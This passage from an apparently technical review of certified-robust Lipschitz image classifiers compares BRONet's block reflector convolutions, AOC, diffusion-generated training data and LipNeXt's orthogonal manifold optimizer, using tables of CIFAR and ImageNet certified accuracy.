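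The formula requires inverting only VᵀV, an n×n matrix. When n = m/2, this takes about an eighth of the arithmetic needed to invert an m×m matrix. The formula is also exact, whereas two rival orthogonal convolutions are approximate: SOC truncates a series, and LOT uses repeated approximation.

A block reflector can't represent every orthogonal matrix. It is always symmetric, with eigenvalues −1 (n times) and 1 (m − n times), so applying it twice gives back the original vector. A single layer therefore can't represent a 30-degree rotation of the plane. If V were square and invertible, W would be −I for any V, and the layer couldn't learn anything.

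In the ImageNet setting, m = 588 and n = 294, so a dense block reflector has 86,436 degrees of freedom, about half the 172,578 of a general orthogonal matrix of that size. Depth can make up for this, because two half-rank reflectors can produce any rotation in an even number of dimensions, just as two reflections of the plane make a rotation. BRONet has a MinMax activation between its layers, so this doesn't prove what the network can represent, but it makes the restriction look less serious.

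Lai and colleagues tested four values of n on CIFAR-100 in two small BRONets. They concluded that n = m/2 works best. That is true of clean accuracy, but n = m/2 gave the lowest certified accuracy at 36/255 in both networks:

| n | Clean accuracy, 512 channels (%) | Certified accuracy, 512 channels (%) | Certified accuracy, 256 channels (%) | Minutes per epoch, 512 channels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
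| m/8 | 52.8 | 40.2 | 39.2 | 1.57 |
| m/4 | 54.0 | 40.2 | 39.5 | 1.92 |
| m/2 | 54.1 | 39.7 | 39.0 | 2.82 |
| 3m/4 | 53.5 | 39.8 | 39.5 | 3.75 |

Certified accuracy varies by at most half a percentage point across ranks in either network, while training time more than doubles from the lowest rank to the highest. On these datasets, a rank below m/2 looks like the better choice.

### From matrices to convolutions

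For a convolution, V is a kernel, and VᵀV is itself a convolution. Its inverse usually has no small kernel, which makes the formula awkward to apply pixel by pixel. Lai and colleagues therefore work frequency by frequency, as Cayley layers do, and treat the map as if it wrapped around at the edges:

1. Pad the feature map and the kernel V with zeros to the same size. With a 3×3 kernel, a 16×16 map grows to 18×18.
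2. Take the Fourier transform of both. At each of the 324 frequencies, the map is now a vector with one complex number per channel, and V is a complex matrix with n columns.
3. Build the block reflector from V's matrix at that frequency, using the conjugate transpose in place of the transpose, and multiply the vector by it.
4. Transform the result back into an image-like map, whose values are real again.

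With suitable scaling, the Fourier transform and its inverse preserve length, and so does each reflector, so the entire convolution is orthogonal. Because the input is real, half of the frequencies mirror the other half, and the program can skip one half.

Because of the inverse, an output value can depend on the whole map even though V covers only 3×3 positions. The convolution is symmetric, like the matrix. If it moves a signal from channel a to channel b one pixel to the right, it also moves a signal from b to a one pixel to the left, with the same weight. A single BRO convolution therefore can't shift all channels to the right.

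Dense orthogonal layers require no extra computation after training. A BRO convolution still does, because a program can store the reflectors but must apply Fourier transforms for every new feature map.

### BRONet on ImageNet

The ImageNet version of BRONet is only partly orthogonal. It has a stem and six further convolutions with penalized norms, followed by eight BRO convolutions and eight Cholesky-orthogonalized dense layers. Lai and colleagues found that the network trained better when the early layers' norms could change during training. Power iteration is therefore still needed to measure the norms of the first seven layers.

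They also replaced the learned convolution that shrinks the feature map in LiResNet's neck with ℓ2 pooling, which divides each channel into non-overlapping patches and replaces each patch with its ℓ2 norm. For example, a patch with values 3, 4, 0 and 0 becomes 5. The squared outputs have the same sum as the squared inputs, so pooling preserves the norm of the feature vector. Changing a patch changes its norm by at most the norm of the change, so the Lipschitz constant is 1.

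Average pooling also has Lipschitz constant 1 if the average of four values is multiplied by 2, but it loses signals that cancel out. For a patch with values 3, −3, 0 and 0, it gives 0, while ℓ2 pooling gives 4.24. However, ℓ2 pooling loses the signs of the values and their positions within the patch.

The last two steps of the ImageNet ablation, both with the logit annealing loss and without generated images, are:

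| Network | Clean accuracy (%) | Certified, 36/255 (%) | Certified, 72/255 (%) | Certified, 108/255 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LiResNet | 47.8 | 36.6 | 26.7 | 18.7 |
| with ℓ2 pooling | 48.8 | 37.1 | 26.8 | 18.8 |
| with ℓ2 pooling and BRO convolutions | 49.3 | 37.6 | 27.9 | 19.6 |

Pooling and the BRO convolutions each add half a point of certified accuracy at 36/255. At 72/255 and 108/255, the BRO convolutions add 1.1 and 0.8 points, while pooling adds only 0.1 at each radius and mostly improves clean accuracy. Without logit annealing, the two steps together raise certified accuracy at 36/255 by 1.1 points, so their benefit doesn't depend on the loss.

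The BRO step changes the architecture as well as the type of layer. The backbone grows from 12 convolutions to 14, and the ImageNet version keeps the padding that each BRO convolution adds instead of cutting it off, because Lai and colleagues found that this preserved useful information. If the stem produces a 16×16 map, as in LiResNet, eight such layers enlarge it to 32×32. Some of the half point may come from the extra layers or the larger map.

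LipNeXt now certifies 41.2 percent at this radius. It kept ℓ2 pooling but dropped the BRO convolutions. Hu and colleagues consider Fourier-based convolutions one of the obstacles to building larger Lipschitz networks.

### How much the choice of layer matters

Lai and colleagues also put seven kinds of convolution into the same LiResNet architecture and trained each version with generated images and logit annealing. Memory limits forced them to use fewer layers for three of the Fourier-based methods. Certified accuracy is at 36/255:

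| Convolution | Layers | Parameters (millions) | CIFAR-10 (%) | CIFAR-100 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LOT | 2 | 59 | 76.4 | 47.6 |
| Cholesky | 6 | 68 | 76.6 | 47.4 |
| SLL | 12 | 83 | 76.8 | 47.6 |
| Cayley | 6 | 68 | 77.7 | 48.7 |
| Penalized norm | 12 | 83 | 78.1 | 48.9 |
| SOC | 12 | 83 | 78.2 | 48.9 |
| BRO | 12 | 68 | 78.3 | 49.1 |

The top three are within 0.2 points of each other on both datasets, a difference of at most 20 of the 10,000 test images, which is too small to rank them. At 108/255 on CIFAR-100, their order is partly reversed, with SOC certifying 27.8 percent, the penalized convolutions 27.6 and BRO 27.2. Cayley comes within 0.6 points of the best result at 36/255 with half as many layers, so it might have matched the others at equal depth.

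The penalized convolutions do as well as the orthogonal ones here, perhaps partly because training makes them nearly orthogonal. Hu and colleagues report this change in AOL, CPL and SLL layers, which need not be orthogonal at the start.

In 2023, SLL convolutions trailed the best LiResNet by 10.5 points on CIFAR-10. In this table, they trail the penalized convolutions by only 1.3 points, so most of the earlier gap probably came from the training settings and the data.

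Differences are somewhat larger in LipConvNets, the simpler networks that papers on orthogonal layers often use. With an initial width of 64 channels, certified accuracy on CIFAR-100 was 36.7 percent with BRO, 36.1 percent with LOT and 35.5 percent with SOC. The layers differ far more in the time and memory they need. Training with LOT took 4.7 times as long as with BRO, and on Tiny-ImageNet LOT ran out of memory at any width above 32. SOC trained slightly faster than BRO at this width but took almost eight times as long to classify the test images.

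If layers are nearly equal in accuracy, a designer can choose by speed and memory and use the time and memory saved for a larger network or a longer training run. Brau and colleagues also decline to rank the available layers, because the best choice depends on the memory, the available compute, the architecture and the radius.

### Orthogonal convolutions without Fourier transforms

The early layers of conventional networks such as ResNet-34 work on feature maps much larger than LiResNet's 16×16, and Fourier-based methods require a lot of computation at those sizes. *An Adaptive Orthogonal Convolution Scheme for Efficient and Flexible CNN Architectures* (Boissin et al., 2025) introduces adaptive orthogonal convolution (AOC), which avoids this problem by building an ordinary small kernel that is orthogonal.

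AOC extends BCOP, one of the earliest orthogonal convolutions. BCOP builds its convolutions from kernels that cover two neighbouring pixels. Each kernel splits every pixel's feature vector into two perpendicular parts, leaves one in place and moves the other to the neighbouring pixel. Each part is kept exactly once, so the feature map's ℓ2 norm stays the same. Combining horizontal and vertical kernels with an orthogonal matrix gives a larger orthogonal kernel.

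AOC adds a second kernel so that the convolution can also shrink the feature map. This kernel multiplies non-overlapping patches by an orthogonal matrix, as LiResNet's stem would if its matrix were orthogonal. The program merges both kernels into one before it processes any images. The computation needed for the merge depends on the kernel and the number of channels, not on the size of the image or the batch.

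Boissin and colleagues measured training time and memory for a ResNet-34 on 224×224 images, relative to ordinary convolutions:

| Convolution | Batch size | Training time | Training memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| AOC | 128 | 1.75× | 1.15× |
| BCOP | 128 | 2.85× | 1.84× |
| Cayley | 128 | 4.27× | 4.07× |
| SOC | 128 | 4.86× | 2.73× |
| AOC | 512 | 1.13× | 1.04× |
| BCOP | 512 | 2.03× | 1.38× |

They also trained AOC networks with 53 million parameters on ImageNet. The one they trained for robustness reached 42.1 percent clean accuracy and 26.3 percent certified accuracy at 36/255. That is 8.7 points below the 2023 LiResNet and 11.3 below BRONet without generated images. (Their table marks the 2023 LiResNet result as using extra data, but that network trained on ImageNet alone.)

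The low figure is weak evidence about the AOC layer itself, because the rest of the system differed too. In their main experiments, Boissin and colleagues used neither normalized class vectors in the last layer nor certificate regularization. They also state the certificate in its looser √2 · L form. On CIFAR-10, switching from their own setup to LiResNet's training recipe, which includes generated images, raised AOC's certified accuracy from 64.3 to 75.0 percent, only 3.1 points below CHORD LiResNet.

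A second ImageNet network with the same number of parameters, trained for accuracy with different loss settings, classified 68.2 percent of the images correctly. Its certified accuracy at 36/255 was zero, so nearly all of its correct predictions had margins below the 0.2 that this radius requires. Networks with orthogonal layers can therefore fit ImageNet far better than certified networks do, and much of the accuracy loss in certified networks comes from training for wider margins.

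## Generated training images

Changing the training data has raised certified accuracy more than changing the type of layer. In 2023, Hu, Zou and colleagues added images generated by a diffusion model to the training sets of CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and Tiny-ImageNet, and LiResNet's certified accuracy at a radius of 36/255 rose by about three points on each. They left out ImageNet because earlier work on defences without guarantees had found diminishing returns there. The CHORD follow-up refined the method and applied it to ImageNet.

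A diffusion model is a network that has learned to remove noise from images. It can start from pure noise, remove a little at a time, and end with a new image. A class-conditional model also takes a class as input, so every image comes with a label.

### The pipeline

Hu, Leino and colleagues prepare their CIFAR training data as follows:

1. Train a class-conditional diffusion model on the dataset's own training images.
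2. Sample images from it, and label each with the requested class.
3. Run an ordinary, non-robust classifier on every sampled image and record the probability it gives to that label.
4. Drop the 20 percent of images with the lowest probabilities.
5. Fill each training batch of 1,024 with 256 real and 768 generated images.

Steps 3 and 4 remove images that don't match their labels. The classifier that does this is 94 percent accurate on CIFAR-10 and 86 percent accurate on CIFAR-100.

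The filtered CIFAR-10 set that Lai and colleagues later used for BRONet has 4 million generated images, 80 times as many as the real training set. Over 800 epochs with this mix, training uses each real image 800 times and each generated image about 30 times.

### Generator, filter and mixing ratio

Hu, Leino and colleagues varied the pipeline with CHORD LiResNet. They compared the 2023 generator, IDDPM, with a newer one called EDM. On CIFAR-10, EDM has a Fréchet inception distance of 1.79, against 3.27 for IDDPM. This distance measures how far the statistics of generated images are from those of real ones, so lower is better. Certified accuracy is at 36/255:

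| Generator | Filter | Real : generated | CIFAR-10 (%) | CIFAR-100 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | none | 1:0 | 69.2 | 39.0 |
| IDDPM | no | 1:1 | 75.6 | 46.5 |
| IDDPM | yes | 1:1 | 75.9 | 47.6 |
| EDM | no | 1:1 | 76.1 | 47.3 |
| EDM | yes | 1:1 | 76.5 | 48.5 |
| EDM | yes | 1:2 | 77.1 | 49.2 |
| EDM | yes | 1:3 | 78.1 | 50.1 |
| EDM | yes | 0:1 | 75.4 | 47.6 |

Most of the gain comes from having generated images at all. The older generator without a filter adds 6.4 points on CIFAR-10 and 7.5 on CIFAR-100. The better generator adds another 0.5 to 0.9 points. The filter adds 0.3 to 0.4 points on CIFAR-10 and 1.1 to 1.2 on CIFAR-100, where there are more classes and the diffusion model more often produces an image that doesn't match its label. On CIFAR-10, the gains from the better generator and the filter are small enough to be noise. *Raising the Bar for Certified Adversarial Robustness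 with Diffusion Models* (Altstidl, Dobre and colleagues, 2023) warns that minor changes, even a different random seed, can move certified accuracy by 0.5 to 1 point.

Training on generated images alone beats training on real images alone by 6.2 points on CIFAR-10 and 8.6 on CIFAR-100, even though the generator was trained only on those same real images. Training on a mix of the two works best.

The effect of the ratio is less clear. The 2023 recipe and the final 2024 recipe both use 256 real images per batch. If the other mixed runs also did, going from 1:1 to 1:3 doubled the number of images the network processed, and some of the 1.6-point gain may come from the extra training.

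Altstidl and colleagues avoided this problem by keeping each epoch at 50,000 images, 70 percent of them generated. Their largest LiResNet, which has 18 blocks but only 256 channels, still gained 2.9 points on CIFAR-10, and a network of LOT layers gained 4.7. When the networks trained on real images alone, tripling the number of epochs changed certified accuracy by only 0.1 points in either one. With 5 million generated images available, tripling the epochs added 1.3 points for the LiResNet and 1.6 for the LOT network. Extra computation therefore seems to help only when there are new images to train on.

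The size of the generated set mattered little in the same experiments. The LOT network's certified accuracy was 68.9 percent with 1 million generated images, and 69.0 or 69.1 percent with 5 or 10 million. Brau and colleagues cite Prach and Lampert's measurement that doubling the CIFAR-10 training set raises certified accuracy by about 5 percent. That rule can't hold for generated images over this range, since going from 1 to 10 million is more than three doublings and raised accuracy by at most 0.2 points.

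### Outside data

Hu, Zou and colleagues wrote in 2023 that they used no external data to generate their images. This was true of their method, since IDDPM was trained only on each dataset's training images and they applied no filter.

The 2024 recipe relies indirectly on outside data. Its filter is a ResNeXt network pretrained on 940 million outside images, and Hu, Leino and colleagues retrained only its last layer on each dataset. None of the outside images enter the training set, but they influence which generated images are kept. The CIFAR results of BRONet and LipNeXt with generated images share at least part of this dependence, because both teams used image sets that Hu, Leino and colleagues had released. The effect on the scores is probably small, since EDM images raise certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 69.2 to 76.1 percent even without the filter.

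For ImageNet, Hu, Leino and colleagues sampled 2 million images with a generator called guided diffusion. They may have filtered these images, since they write that the other settings match those on CIFAR, but they describe the filtering classifier only for the three smaller datasets. Lai and colleagues sampled 2 million ImageNet images with a newer generator, EDM2. They probably didn't filter them, since they call their CIFAR images filtered but mention no filter for ImageNet.

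EDM2 has a different link to outside data, through the Stable Diffusion autoencoder. Its 512×512 models generate images in a compressed code, and the autoencoder, which was trained on images from outside ImageNet, turns that code into pixels. BRONet's result with generated images therefore depends on outside data, and it is unclear whether CHORD LiResNet's ImageNet result does too.

### Results on ImageNet

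CHORD LiResNet reached 49.0 percent clean and 38.3 percent certified accuracy at 36/255, compared with 45.6 and 35.0 percent for the 2023 network. Both the layers and the data had changed, so these figures alone can't show which caused the improvement.

The runs by Lai and colleagues separate the two. They trained three networks on ImageNet, each without and with generated images:

| Network | Clean accuracy (%) | Certified, 36/255 (%) | Certified, 108/255 (%) |
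|---|---|---|---|
| LiResNet | 47.3 → 50.9 | 35.3 → 38.4 | 16.9 → 18.9 |
| LiResNet with logit annealing | 47.8 → 51.0 | 36.6 → 39.4 | 18.7 → 20.6 |
| BRONet with logit annealing | 49.3 → 52.3 | 37.6 → 40.7 | 19.6 → 21.6 |

"LiResNet" almost certainly refers to the same network in both runs, which is necessary for the comparison to be useful. The parameter count shows that the run without generated images used the CHORD version. For the run with generated images, Lai and colleagues describe changes to the data and the batch and state that all other settings stayed the same.

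On this evidence, generated images account for nearly all of the 2024 improvement. With real images only, the CHORD version certifies 35.3 percent, 0.3 points more than the 2023 network. With generated images added, it certifies 38.4 percent, close to the published 38.3. By the same comparisons, the 5.7-point rise from 35.0 percent in 2023 to BRONet's 40.7 consists of 0.3 points from the CHORD version, 2.3 from BRONet's layers, pooling and loss, and 3.1 from generated images.

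The 3.1-point gain may come partly from longer training. Adding generated images changed each batch from 1,024 real images to 512 real and 512 generated ones. If an epoch still meant one pass through the real images, 400 epochs took about a million weight updates instead of 500,000. On CIFAR-10, longer training on real images alone barely helped, but those networks had only 50,000 images to learn from. Training a LiResNet for 800 epochs on only real ImageNet images would show whether longer training contributed to the gain.

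The newer generator, EDM2, made little visible difference to certified accuracy, which was 38.4 percent compared with 38.3 percent for guided diffusion. Clean accuracy was 1.9 points higher with EDM2, but Lai and colleagues also trained for a smaller radius, which favours clean accuracy. They used 72/255, whereas Hu, Leino and colleagues used 108/255 on CIFAR and apparently on ImageNet too.

Generated images add much less on ImageNet than on CIFAR-10, where CHORD LiResNet gained 8.9 points. The ImageNet experiments used much less generated data relative to the original training set, since 2 million images is only about 1.6 times that set's size.

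### Data and architecture together

Dividing the gain between data and layers assumes that each contributes the same amount with or without the other. On CIFAR they don't. The next table compares the 2023 LiResNet with CHORD LiResNet, using unfiltered IDDPM images at 1:1 in both cases:

| Network | CIFAR-10, real only (%) | CIFAR-10, with generated (%) | CIFAR-100, real only (%) | CIFAR-100, with generated (%) |
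|---|---|---|---|---|
| LiResNet (2023) | 66.9 | 70.0 | 38.3 | 41.5 |
| CHORD LiResNet | 69.2 | 75.6 | 39.0 | 46.5 |

The orthogonal dense layers add 2.3 points on CIFAR-10 without generated images and 5.6 with them. On CIFAR-100, they add 0.7 and 5.0. Lai and colleagues got somewhat higher scores for CHORD LiResNet on real images, 69.8 and 40.2 percent, which narrows the difference but doesn't remove it. The extra layers increase capacity, but the CIFAR training sets are apparently too small for the network to use it fully.

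Nobody has trained the 2023 network on ImageNet with generated images. If it gained less than 3.1 points from them, the CHORD layers would add more with generated images than the 0.3 points they add on real images alone. BRONet leads LiResNet by 2.3 points on ImageNet both with and without generated images, so the gain from BRONet's changes does not appear to depend on them.

### Why generated images help

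Hu, Leino and colleagues think that generated images help because they are easier to classify. They believe that Lipschitz networks waste capacity on memorizing hard images. If so, adding easy images would make the hard ones a smaller share of the training data and leave more capacity for a robust boundary. This would also explain why generated images don't always help ordinary classifiers, which have enough capacity to learn something useful from the hard images. Hu, Leino and colleagues cite work by Azizi and colleagues in which adding six times as many generated images as real ones lowered an ordinary network's ImageNet accuracy.

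The direct evidence that generated images are easier is that training accuracy rises faster on them. But the 2023 recipe applied strong random distortions, called RandAugment, only to the real images. If the 2024 runs did the same, the generated images were easier partly because they were not distorted. The filter's benefit is also ambiguous, because dropping low-scoring images removes mislabeled images as well as difficult ones. A cleaner test would drop the hardest real images and measure whether certified accuracy rises.

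Altstidl and colleagues favour a more familiar explanation, that generated images reduce overfitting. They measured the gap between training and test accuracy in networks trained on real CIFAR-10 images, then retrained the networks with generated images. Networks that began with a wider gap gained more certified accuracy, and the gap mostly disappeared after retraining. The pattern held within each of four architectures, including small LiResNets, although the gain for a given gap differed between architectures.

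They also deliberately varied the amount of overfitting in SortNet, a network that certifies against changes of up to 8/255 in every pixel value at once. Dropout, a standard way to limit overfitting, randomly switches off parts of a network during training. Without generated images, removing dropout widened the gap from 4.2 to 12.9 points and lowered certified accuracy from 39.7 to 37.4 percent. With generated images, SortNet reached 41.7 percent without dropout and 41.3 percent with it, so the images had made dropout unnecessary. This experiment is stronger evidence than the correlation, though SortNet is a very different network from LiResNet.

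Overfitting can also mean that test performance declines late in training. A network can do better on its training images than on new ones without this decline, and Altstidl and colleagues found little of it. On average, certified accuracy at the end of training was less than half a point below its peak.

The two explanations fit different networks. LiResNet with 12 blocks and 512 channels could not overfit CIFAR-10, which makes the capacity argument plausible for it. Generated images raised its clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 by only 0.8 points but its certified accuracy by about three, so they mostly widened margins on images it already classified correctly. Larger networks can overfit more easily. When Hu and colleagues enlarged LipNeXt on CIFAR, clean accuracy kept rising while certified accuracy began to fall, which they attribute to overfitting on a small dataset. With generated images,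 doubling the network from 256 to 512 million parameters raised certified accuracy at radius 36/255 on CIFAR-10 from 79.2 to 81.7 percent.

Neither explanation has been properly tested on ImageNet. Altstidl and colleagues skipped it, calling deterministic guarantees there "close to random guessing". However, LiResNet had already reached 14.2 percent certified accuracy at radius 1, while a random guess among 1,000 classes is right 0.1 percent of the time. In the runs by Lai and colleagues, the share of LiResNet's correct predictions that it could certify rose only from 74.6 to 75.4 percent. About 2.7 points of the 3.1-point gain therefore came from classifying more images correctly, and only 0.4 from certifying a larger share. That looks more like better generalization than capacity freed for robustness, but the gap between training and test accuracy would be better evidence, and none of these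 teams reports it for ImageNet.

The best ImageNet result no longer requires generated images. LipNeXt reaches 41.2 percent certified accuracy at radius 36/255 without them, half a percentage point more than BRONet reaches with 2 million. Hu and colleagues report no ImageNet run that combines LipNeXt with generated images.

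## LipNeXt: orthogonal training at a billion parameters

LiResNet improved little beyond about a dozen blocks and 512 channels, and BRONet's Fourier transforms made larger networks computationally demanding to train. LipNeXt, which Hu and colleagues published in 2026, has 32 blocks and up to 5,792 channels. The largest version has 2 billion parameters, and certified accuracy was still rising at that size. Training such large networks is practical because LipNeXt's optimizer keeps weight matrices orthogonal without converting them, and its blocks shift channels sideways instead of convolving them.

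### Moving along the set of orthogonal matrices

CHORD LiResNet and BRONet rebuild their orthogonal matrices from unconstrained ones at every training step. LipNeXt stores the orthogonal matrix X and changes the update rule so that X stays orthogonal. This is called manifold optimization because the orthogonal matrices form a curved surface, or manifold, within the space of all matrices. The technique is well established, but Hu and colleagues know of no earlier use in certification.

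An ordinary update subtracts a multiple of the gradient G from X, which almost always leaves the surface. A small change D keeps XᵀX equal to I, to first order, only if XᵀD is antisymmetric, meaning that its transpose equals its negative. The optimizer therefore extracts the antisymmetric part of XᵀG:

A = ½(XᵀG − GᵀX).

The product XA is the projected gradient, the direction along the surface in which the loss rises fastest.

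A straight step along −XA would still leave the surface, because the surface curves away from it. The optimizer instead multiplies X by a matrix exponential:

X_new = X · exp(−ηA), where exp(B) = I + B + B²/2 + B³/6 + …

Here η is the learning rate. The exponential of an antisymmetric matrix is always orthogonal, and so is its product with X.

Suppose X is the 2×2 identity, G has rows (3, 1) and (−1, 2), and η is 0.1. The ordinary update gives rows (0.7, −0.1) and (0.1, 0.8), which shrink most vectors by 20 to 30 percent. The antisymmetric part A has rows (0, 1) and (−1, 0). A straight step along it gives rows (1, −0.1) and (0.1, 1), which lengthen every vector by 0.5 percent, and 1,000 of these steps would make a vector 145 times as long. The exponential gives rows (0.995, −0.100) and (0.100, 0.995), a rotation by 5.7 degrees that preserves length exactly.

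LipNeXt combines this rule with Adam, a standard optimizer that averages recent gradients and rescales each entry by its typical size. The rescaling preserves antisymmetry if Adam averages A, because mirrored entries of A have the same size and get the same scaling. Hu and colleagues' pseudocode instead averages XA and exponentiates the result directly, which would not generally produce an orthogonal matrix. Their formula for the update without Adam is correct, so this is probably a slip in the pseudocode.

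### A short series, averaged steps and one SVD per epoch

Computing an exact matrix exponential for every layer at every step would be too slow. Small steps need only a few terms of the series, so Hu and colleagues choose the number of terms by the step's Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of its squared entries. The last column shows the largest change in a vector's length that each truncated series can cause, which follows from the eigenvalues of an antisymmetric matrix:

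| Norm of the step | Last term of the series | Largest error in length per step |
|---|---|---|
| below 0.05 | B²/2 | 0.00002% too long |
| 0.05 to 0.25 | B³/6 | 0.004% too short |
| 0.25 to 1 | B⁴/24 | 0.08% too short |
| 1 or more | exact exponential | none |

SOC, the older orthogonal convolution, also truncates this series, but it exponentiates the whole weight instead of one update step. For a rotation by 2 radians, the series up to the fourth term gives a sine of 0.67, but the true value is 0.91. For a step of 0.03 radians, the series up to the second term gives the sine accurately to five decimal places.

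Wider networks benefit less from the approximation because the Frobenius norm of a step increases with width. If every entry of a 4,096×4,096 step had size 0.001, a typical learning rate, the norm would be 4.1 and the program would have to compute the exact exponential. Adam's steps are usually smaller than the learning rate because noisy gradients partly cancel. Hu and colleagues do not report how often training used each row of the table.

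LipNeXt adds two corrections. One adapts Lookahead, a method that smooths training by periodically returning halfway to an earlier set of weights. Averaging two orthogonal matrices would not give an orthogonal matrix, so the optimizer adds up the exponents of the last few steps, goes back to where those steps began, and applies half the sum. Adding exponents only approximates multiplying the rotations, since the product of rotations in many dimensions depends on their order, but the approximation is good for small steps.

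The other correction removes the accumulated error at the end of each epoch. The program computes the singular value decomposition X = UΣVᵀ and replaces X with UVᵀ, the nearest orthogonal matrix, whose singular values are all 1. Over 1,250 steps, roughly one ImageNet epoch in batches of 1,024, the second-order series could stretch a matrix by at most 0.024 percent.

This adds at most five matrix multiplications to each update. For a matrix with 4,096 rows and a feature map with 256 positions, five multiplications take as much arithmetic as applying the matrix to 80 images, which is modest compared with a batch of 1,024.

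### Inside a LipNeXt block

A block takes a feature map X with C channels and does the following:

1. Add a learned position embedding p, one number per position that is the same for all channels.
2. Multiply the channel vector at each position by an orthogonal matrix R.
3. Move some channels by one position. With the usual setting, one sixteenth of the channels move up, one sixteenth down, one sixteenth left and one sixteenth right. The other three quarters stay in place. Values that leave the map on one side re-enter on the opposite side.
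4. Multiply by Rᵀ, which reverses the rotation in step 2.
5. Multiply by a second orthogonal matrix M and add an offset b.
6. Apply β-Abs, which takes the absolute value of a fixed share β of the channels and leaves the others unchanged.

The block outputs β-Abs(M · Rᵀ · S(R(X + p)) + b), where S is the shift. Adding p or b does not change the difference between two inputs, and every other step either preserves the length of that difference or cannot increase it. The block therefore has Lipschitz constant 1.

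Without the shift, R and Rᵀ would cancel, and steps 2 to 4 would do nothing. In this sense the block is still residual. Writing X′ for X + p, steps 2 to 4 compute

X′ + Rᵀ(S − I)R X′,

an unchanged copy plus a correction that comes only from the shifted quarter of the channels. The usual bound for residual blocks would be 3 here, because S − I can double the length of a vector whose values alternate in sign. The true constant is 1, and the program needs no power iteration to find it. M then mixes the copy and the correction, so, as in LiResNet, no path carries the input unchanged through the backbone.

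Steps 2 to 4 are mathematically a convolution, although LipNeXt runs no convolution operations and Hu and colleagues call it convolution-free. These steps split each position's feature vector into five perpendicular parts, keep one in place and send the other four to the neighbouring positions. A 3×3 kernel can do exactly the same with non-zero weights only at its centre and the four positions directly above, below, left and right of it. BCOP builds its kernels from similar splits.

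LipNeXt's version needs two matrix multiplications per position, because the program multiplies M and Rᵀ together before applying them, while a general 3×3 convolution needs nine. R is a square matrix that the optimizer can keep orthogonal directly. Brau and colleagues know of no comparable update for a convolution kernel and consider finding one an open question.

β-Abs replaces MinMax and can reproduce it. For a pair (a, b), a 45-degree rotation gives (a − b)/√2 and (a + b)/√2. Taking the absolute value of the first number and rotating back gives the larger of a and b, followed by the smaller. The orthogonal matrices around the activation can supply these rotations, so MinMax corresponds to β = 0.5. LipNeXt uses β = 0.75 by default, which makes the block more nonlinear.

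After the last block, ℓ2 pooling reduces each channel to its norm over the whole map. This replaces LiResNet's neck, whose layers have rectangular matrices that the new optimizer does not handle.

### The theorem about shifts

Hu and colleagues motivate the shift with a theorem about depthwise convolutions, which filter each channel separately. They state that if the feature map wraps around at its edges, a depthwise filter preserves the length of every input if and only if its kernel has exactly one non-zero entry, equal to 1 or −1. Such a kernel can only shift the channel and flip its sign.

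The statement is too broad. On a ring of four positions, the filter (½, ½, ½, −½) has four non-zero entries, yet it preserves the length of every input because its squared entries sum to 1 and its shifted copies are perpendicular to one another. The published proof correctly derives that the squared entries must sum to 1 and that the entries themselves must sum to 1 or −1. It then assumes that all non-zero entries are equal, which does not follow, since the four-point filter meets both conditions with unequal entries.

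The theorem does hold for kernels up to about half as wide as the map. Suppose a one-dimensional kernel has more than one non-zero entry, and the first and last, a and b, are a distance s apart. To preserve length, the kernel must be perpendicular to a copy of itself shifted by s. But if s is less than half the length of the circular map, the non-zero parts of the kernel and the copy overlap only where a lines up with b, so their inner product is ab, which is not zero. A length-preserving kernel of this size can therefore have only one non-zero entry. The argument extends to two dimensions, and a 3×3 kernel on a 16×16 map is well within the limit.

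Even in its correct form, the theorem covers only filters that keep channels separate. It shows that a designer who wants to separate spatial mixing from channel mixing, while preserving length, has to use shifts. A certified network can instead use layers that mix channels. BCOP, AOC and BRO do this and preserve length with many non-zero weights, as does LipNeXt's own sequence of rotation, shift and reverse rotation. Menon et al. (2025), in *LipShiFT*, had already made a Lipschitz version of ShiftViT, a vision network that shifts channels in place of attention.

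### What each part contributes on CIFAR

Hu and colleagues tested the design choices on a network with 32 blocks and 2,048 channels. Certified accuracy is at radius 36/255:

| Version | CIFAR-10, clean (%) | CIFAR-10, certified (%) | CIFAR-100, certified (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full system | 85.0 | 73.2 | 44.1 |
| No SVD each epoch | 84.8 | 72.3 | 43.3 |
| No averaging of steps | 84.4 | 72.4 | 43.5 |
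| No shift | 62.2 | 53.6 | 32.0 |
| All channels shifted | 79.0 | 67.4 | 39.1 |
| No position embedding | 84.3 | 72.1 | 43.2 |
| Zeros at the edges instead of wrap-around | 84.6 | 72.6 | 43.7 |
| Zeros at the edges, no position embedding | 84.5 | 72.4 | 43.5 |
| MinMax | 84.4 | 72.7 | 43.5 |
| β = 0.5 | 84.6 | 72.9 | 43.8 |
| β = 1 | 84.3 | 72.5 | 43.2 |

Only the shift makes a large difference. Without it, the backbone processes each position separately, and the network combines positions only in the final pooling. It still classifies 62.2 percent of CIFAR-10 images correctly, which shows how useful local colour and texture are for classification.

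Shifting every channel lowers certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 by 5.8 points. Hu and colleagues suggest that the network then loses information about where features came from. A simpler explanation is that it effectively becomes two networks that each process half of the positions. If the positions of the map are coloured like a chessboard and every channel moves one step in every block, all information switches colour in each block. On a map with even sides, features that start on different colours therefore never mix before the pooling. Leaving some channels in place prevents this split.

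The remaining changes lower accuracy by 0.3 to 1.1 points, about as much as a different random seed can in such networks. The effects have the same direction on both datasets, which makes them more believable as a group than individually. The edge experiments fit Hu and colleagues' explanation that filling the edges with zeros discards some values but also provides information about where the edges are. Zero filling helps slightly without a position embedding and hurts slightly with one.

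### Results on ImageNet

Hu and colleagues trained separate networks for the two radii, using the EMMA loss and no generated images. The older results appear beside them:

| Network | Parameters (millions) | Generated images | Clean, 36/255 (%) | Certified, 36/255 (%) | Clean, radius 1 (%) | Certified, radius 1 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LiResNet (2023), 12 blocks | 86 | no | 45.6 | 35.0 | – | – |
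| LiResNet (2023), 18 blocks | about 100 | no | – | – | 23.0 | 14.2 |
| CHORD LiResNet | 98 | yes | 49.0 | 38.3 | – | – |
| BRONet | 86 | no | 49.3 | 37.6 | – | – |
| BRONet | 86 | yes | 52.3 | 40.7 | – | – |
| LipNeXt, 4,096 channels | 1,000 | no | 55.9 | 40.3 | 40.2 | 21.1 |
| LipNeXt, 5,792 channels | 2,000 | no | 57.0 | 41.2 | 41.0 | 22.4 |

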